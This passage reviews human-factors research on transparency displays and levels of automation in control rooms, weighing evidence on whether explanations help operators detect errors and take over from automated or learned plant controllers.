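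In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) had participants keep tanks within their limits in a simulated chemical plant, with automation ranging from none to full. Under normal conditions, more automation kept the process in range for longer. After a fault, performance and situation awareness were both worse with full automation than with manual control. In an intermediate version, the computer proposed actions and the participant chose one. Participants handled faults about as well with this version as they did manually, but it lost some of automation's benefit under normal conditions.

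Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, got a different result with licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures. The crews' situation awareness rose as more of the procedure was automated, and the predicted decline in how well they handled failures did not appear.

The same two researchers had earlier presented what appears to be this experiment in a set of slides, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. They give an effect size of 0.30 for awareness, where the scale runs from 0 to 1 and researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large. But the 0.30 comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The overall comparison of the four levels of automation was only borderline (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05), and its effect size works out at

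$$\frac{3\times2.68}{3\times2.68+63}\approx0.11$$

That is still a respectable effect in the opposite direction from the model's prediction, though weaker than the published figure makes it look.

The slides also describe a 2009 experiment, apparently the one with the start-up agent. Automation took a simulated plant from cold to 50% reactor power, and the researchers looked for moments when the operators had lost track. They combined performance data, awareness scores, recordings, interviews and a button that a process expert pressed whenever the crew seemed out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the operator seemed to be following events. After experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. This might also partly explain why the agent displays did no good, since operators who were already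 keeping up had little to gain from them.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that the lumberjack model rests mostly on experiments in which students did simple tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments in the main meta-analysis used participants who weren't students. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so more laboratory data of the same sort won't help. This criticism applies fairly well to the work of Le Blanc and colleagues, who designed their chemical factory so that psychology undergraduates could run it with minimal training.

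The criticism is good, but the nuclear results don't show that takeover from a learned controller will be easy. Small experiments can miss large effects. Suppose that 60% of operators succeed at a takeover without a display and 80% succeed with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, a study in which each operator takes over once would need about

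$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.8\times0.2)}{(0.8-0.6)^2}\approx 78$$

operators in each group. Repeated trials and finer measures reduce the number, but few simulator studies come anywhere near it.

Another difference is that the automation in the procedure experiments carried out steps that crews could read and had practised, so an operator could keep track by following the procedure. A learned policy has no written steps, and an operator will be out of practice after it has run the valves for a year. A simulator session with crews who still do the job by hand can't measure that loss of skill. So the lumberjack model may be wrong about these nuclear crews but right about a plant like Yokkaichi.

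### What happens outside nuclear plants

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more than 1,500 papers and found 17 that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. Over half of the 17 were military studies, and 12 used people with no expertise in the job. The results depended on what the participants had to do.

| Participants' job | Studies | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
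| Judge proposals from the automation | 6 | Better at accepting good ones and rejecting bad ones in three studies; workload unchanged |
| Supervise, and take manual control when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance, with the nuclear agent as an exception |
| Only watch | 6 | No clear pattern, and little performance data |

The second row is the closest match to a control-room operator's job, but apart from the nuclear experiments it covers robots and drones, where taking over meant steering round a hazard or putting a robot back on its track. During quiet hours, an operator's job is more like the third row, which has the least evidence.

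The proposal studies give the most encouraging evidence of appropriate reliance, because participants had to reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. No study that measured decision accuracy found a decline. But this is a count of results rather than a combined estimate, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The search also excluded papers that measured only trust or acceptance, so the 17 studies can't show whether displays generally raise trust more than they raise performance.

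Eight of the studies used the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, a design framework from US military research. Its three levels cover what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, why, and what it expects to happen. In one experiment, the display for a robotic squad member showed its resources at the first level, its priorities at the second and the likely effect on future resources at the third. A display for a plant controller might show its target, the limit that shaped its move and its forecast.

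Skraaning and colleagues looked at the evidence for this framework in 2020 and were not persuaded. Performance sometimes improved, but not reliably with each added level. Trust rose convincingly in some experiments and only in particular blocks of trials in others, while effects on workload were mostly weak. The effects on awareness were small or missing. (They give the small effects as 0.6 to 0.7, which would be enormous, so they probably mean 0.06 to 0.07.)

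Part of the trouble was that designers disagreed about the levels. Some put the same information at different levels, even within one display, so two experiments on "level 2" might have tested different things. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a baseline condition without the framework's information. Testing particular items, such as a forecast or a list of limits, would be more useful for a plant than testing whether level 3 beats level 2.

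A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues is more favourable. According to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), it covered both normal operation and automation failures. Transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed, and it improved situation awareness. This suggests that explanations do more than reassure people. But transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which is useful when the automation is right but dangerous when it is wrong.

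### Twenty-four Army pilots

Few experiments have studied the handover itself. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues did so in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, with 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The pilots did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks.

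A program estimated participants' workload from events in the simulation. It could take over one of their jobs when the estimate was high and hand one back when the estimate was low. The researchers set its performance at about 80% for three of the jobs and 85% for tracking, a little better than a novice, so giving it all the jobs wasn't always the best choice.

In half the sessions, a panel showed pilots the workload estimate and the thresholds for a handover, while in the other half they saw only the automation switches. The sessions also differed in whether the program suggested each handover and left the decision to the pilot, or switched control by itself. Every pilot did all four combinations for ten minutes each, and the simulation sometimes froze so that pilots could answer questions about the situation.

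Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced awareness, and they recommend hiding such information in demanding phases of flight. But their averages, combined here over the two kinds of handover, mostly suggest lower workload and greater awareness with the panel.

| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel visible |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at doing several jobs at once | 0.63 | 0.80 |
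| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Pilots' rating of their workload (out of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Questions about what was going on (out of 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Questions about what would happen next (out of 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The first two rows show the only individual workload measures that differed significantly, and both were better with the panel. The researchers had reversed the signs of these scores so that a higher number would mean more workload, and they may have forgotten this when interpreting the results. Scores for predicting what would happen next more than doubled with the panel, but the summary reports a decline. Only the scores for understanding the present situation fell. Unless the published averages are mislabelled, the experiment is poor evidence for hiding explanations.

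The effect of voluntary handovers is clearer. Pilots averaged 0.84 on questions about the present situation when they decided on each handover, and 0.64 when the program decided. However, one of the questions was which jobs had been automated, which is easier to answer for a pilot who made that decision.

The panel had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098), but the type of handover did (p = 0.002). A large part of the trust measure was how little time pilots spent looking at jobs the automation was doing. Looking away may show trust, but it isn't obviously the right behaviour when the automation performs at 80%. An operator who stops checking a learned controller would also score high for trust on this measure.

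The forced handovers differ greatly from a plant emergency. The program gave tasks back when the pilot had too little to do, whereas a plant operator usually has to take back control of the valves when the workload is about to become far too high, often because the controller has failed.

### Agreeing more, or judging better

The usual criticism of explanations is that they make people agree with a computer even when it is wrong. The standard reference is a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who gave people an AI assistant for tasks such as judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The assistant was about as accurate as the people, and its help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

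A display can raise agreement and raise the number of correct decisions while making people worse at spotting errors. Suppose a controller proposes 100 moves, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad, and the operator follows or overrides each one. These figures are invented:

| | Good moves followed | Bad moves followed | Correct decisions | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 | 0.78 |
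| Display A | 76 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 79 | 0.61 |
| Display B | 68 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 | 1.56 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good from bad from a general tendency to agree:

$$d'=z(\text{share of good moves followed})-z(\text{share of bad moves followed})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A person who follows good and bad moves equally often has a $d'$ of zero, however often that is.

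Display A raises correct decisions from 76 to 79, but the operator catches three bad moves instead of eight. If overriding a good move carries a penalty of 1 and following a bad one carries a penalty of 20, Display A raises the total penalty from 252 to 344, while Display B lowers it to 132. Reporting only accuracy, or only agreement, is not enough to distinguish a display like A from one like B.

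Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate but can also bias them towards agreeing with it. In their own task, managing uncrewed vehicles, transparency improved accuracy but information about the automation's confidence did not. This is a reason not to rely on a confidence figure alone, although pilots in the icing study described earlier benefited from one that changed during the flight.

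More agreement isn't always bad. Pharmer and colleagues gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships. When the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used, people followed it more and performed better. If a display raises agreement equally for good and bad moves, the extra agreement pays as long as

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{\text{cost of following a bad move}}{\text{cost of overriding a good one}}$$

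where $p$ is the share of moves that are good. If the controller is right 99% of the time, the extra agreement pays until a bad move costs 99 times as much as a needless override. During an upset in which it is right only half the time, the limit is 1. The same persuasive display could therefore save money all year and do harm during the few hours when somebody needs to take over.

In 2024, Mietkiewicz, Amazu, Leva and colleagues tested an AI adviser in a simulated process control room. The adviser combined a probabilistic model with reinforcement learning to recommend actions during upsets. It improved performance and reduced workload, but the researchers also reported a possible loss of situation awareness as people came to depend on it. The experiment tested the value of having advice, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explaining that advice. The results suggest that an operator might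 handle an upset well with the adviser but be less prepared if the adviser then failed.

Explanations are less strongly linked to confidence than critics usually claim. People in Amitai and colleagues' driving study were about equally confident with the best and worst explanations, and the Army pilots' panel had no clear effect on trust. Comparable tests of reinforcement-learning explanations from 2025 and 2026 that measure both confidence and accuracy are hard to find. On present evidence, designers should worry more about operators following the controller's bad moves than about operators rating it highly on a questionnaire. They can measure how often operators follow bad moves directly, by including some in the test.

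### Ways to make people check

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they see the computer's suggestion. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs in which people had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective ones least. A forced delay would be a bad idea during an upset. In a quiet hour, operators could use the screen to predict what the controller would do if the feed dropped by 10%, then run the policy and see the answer. Nobody seems to have tested this with plant operators, but it would give them practice predicting the controller's actions and give engineers a record of what operators misunderstand.

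Other researchers have looked at the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to check an answer than to work it out from scratch. They used mazes, where a highlighted route is easy to follow with the eye. Fok and Weld argued the same year that explanations help decisions mainly when they let a person verify the AI's recommendation. This seems right for control rooms too. If a controller is wrong 5% of the time and a wrong move costs 20 minutes of bad product, a check that always catches the error is worth at most

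$$0.05\times20=1\ \text{minute}$$

of lost production. In those terms a two-second glance at a mass balance is cheap, but a page of attribution bars may cost more than it saves.

The ship experiment suggests putting some of the explanation into training. Its participants learned what information the aid used before they started, so this explanation took up no space on the screen. An operator could also learn in advance which sensors a policy reads, what its reward leaves out and how it behaves when a transmitter sticks. Vogl and colleagues also recommend using transparent displays in training, which is sensible however one interprets their averages. But to take over, operators need training in manual control as well as in the controller's logic.

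A more ambitious proposal adapts the amount of explanation to the person. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), participants searched buildings for gunmen with the help of a robot. Each search took about 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but light armour added a 20-second penalty if gunmen were there. The robot recommended which armour to wear and gave one of three amounts of supporting information.

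Akash and colleagues modelled trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. They inferred trust from whether people followed the recommendation, and workload from response time. A control policy then chose how much information to show next. They report that adapting the display in this way can improve the joint performance of person and robot.

Using this approach in a plant is risky because such a model would classify an operator who overrides the controller for being wrong as having too little trust. The display might then be adjusted to persuade the operator more strongly, even though the operator has noticed a real problem. Adapting to workload alone would be safer, for instance by closing the attribution page when the alarm rate rises, but it would still make the screen less predictable at a bad moment.

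### How far the results carry over

The table grades the main experiments that compared explanations or displays. It leaves out those that only changed how much the automation did. "Partly" in the second column means that equipment failed or something interrupted the automation, but there is no sign that the researchers made the automation itself take a bad course of action.

| Study | Trained operators | Automation sometimes wrong | Takeover under time pressure | Control without the explanation | Separate measures |
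|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson, small devices | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, procedure agent | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Lau and colleagues, turbine displays | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Vogl and colleagues, Army pilots | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Bansal and colleagues, text tasks | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
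| Anderson and colleagues, war game | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Amitai and colleagues, highway driving | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |

The nuclear experiments gave trained operators tasks close to taking over a plant, but the automation followed rules that engineers had written. Participants in the game and driving studies worked with learned controllers, but they had no plant to run and nothing to lose. Combining the results doesn't fill the gap, because neither set of studies tested trained operators who had to decide whether an opaque policy was wrong.

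Some findings should still carry over. People can only watch so much at once, whatever controls the valves, so the poor result for the agent's separate displays is a reason to keep explanations next to the equipment. People have tended to agree with explained advice in enough different tasks that engineers should expect the same at their plant until tests there show otherwise. The size of any benefit is much less likely to carry over. Engineers can't use a faster response to a failed pump in a nuclear simulator to estimate how many seconds a forecast would save on a distillation column.

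The evidence for improved takeover is weakest for reward bars and attributions, because none of their user tests included a takeover. The evidence for ecological displays is somewhat stronger, but only for helping operators notice trouble.

The missing kind of failure is now getting attention at the Halden Project in Norway, which ran many of the earlier nuclear experiments. Skraaning's October 2024 slides, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, separate elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic ones. In a systemic failure, the automation may be working exactly as designed. It may be acting on bad readings from a faulty sensor, masking a broken component by compensating for it, or running outside the conditions it was designed for.

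All three can happen to a learned controller, and the last is the same problem as operating outside its training data. The Halden researchers test operators one at a time on a simulated small reactor, partly to find out what helps people handle such failures. The experiments don't yet include a learned policy, because the simulator uses only its built-in automation.
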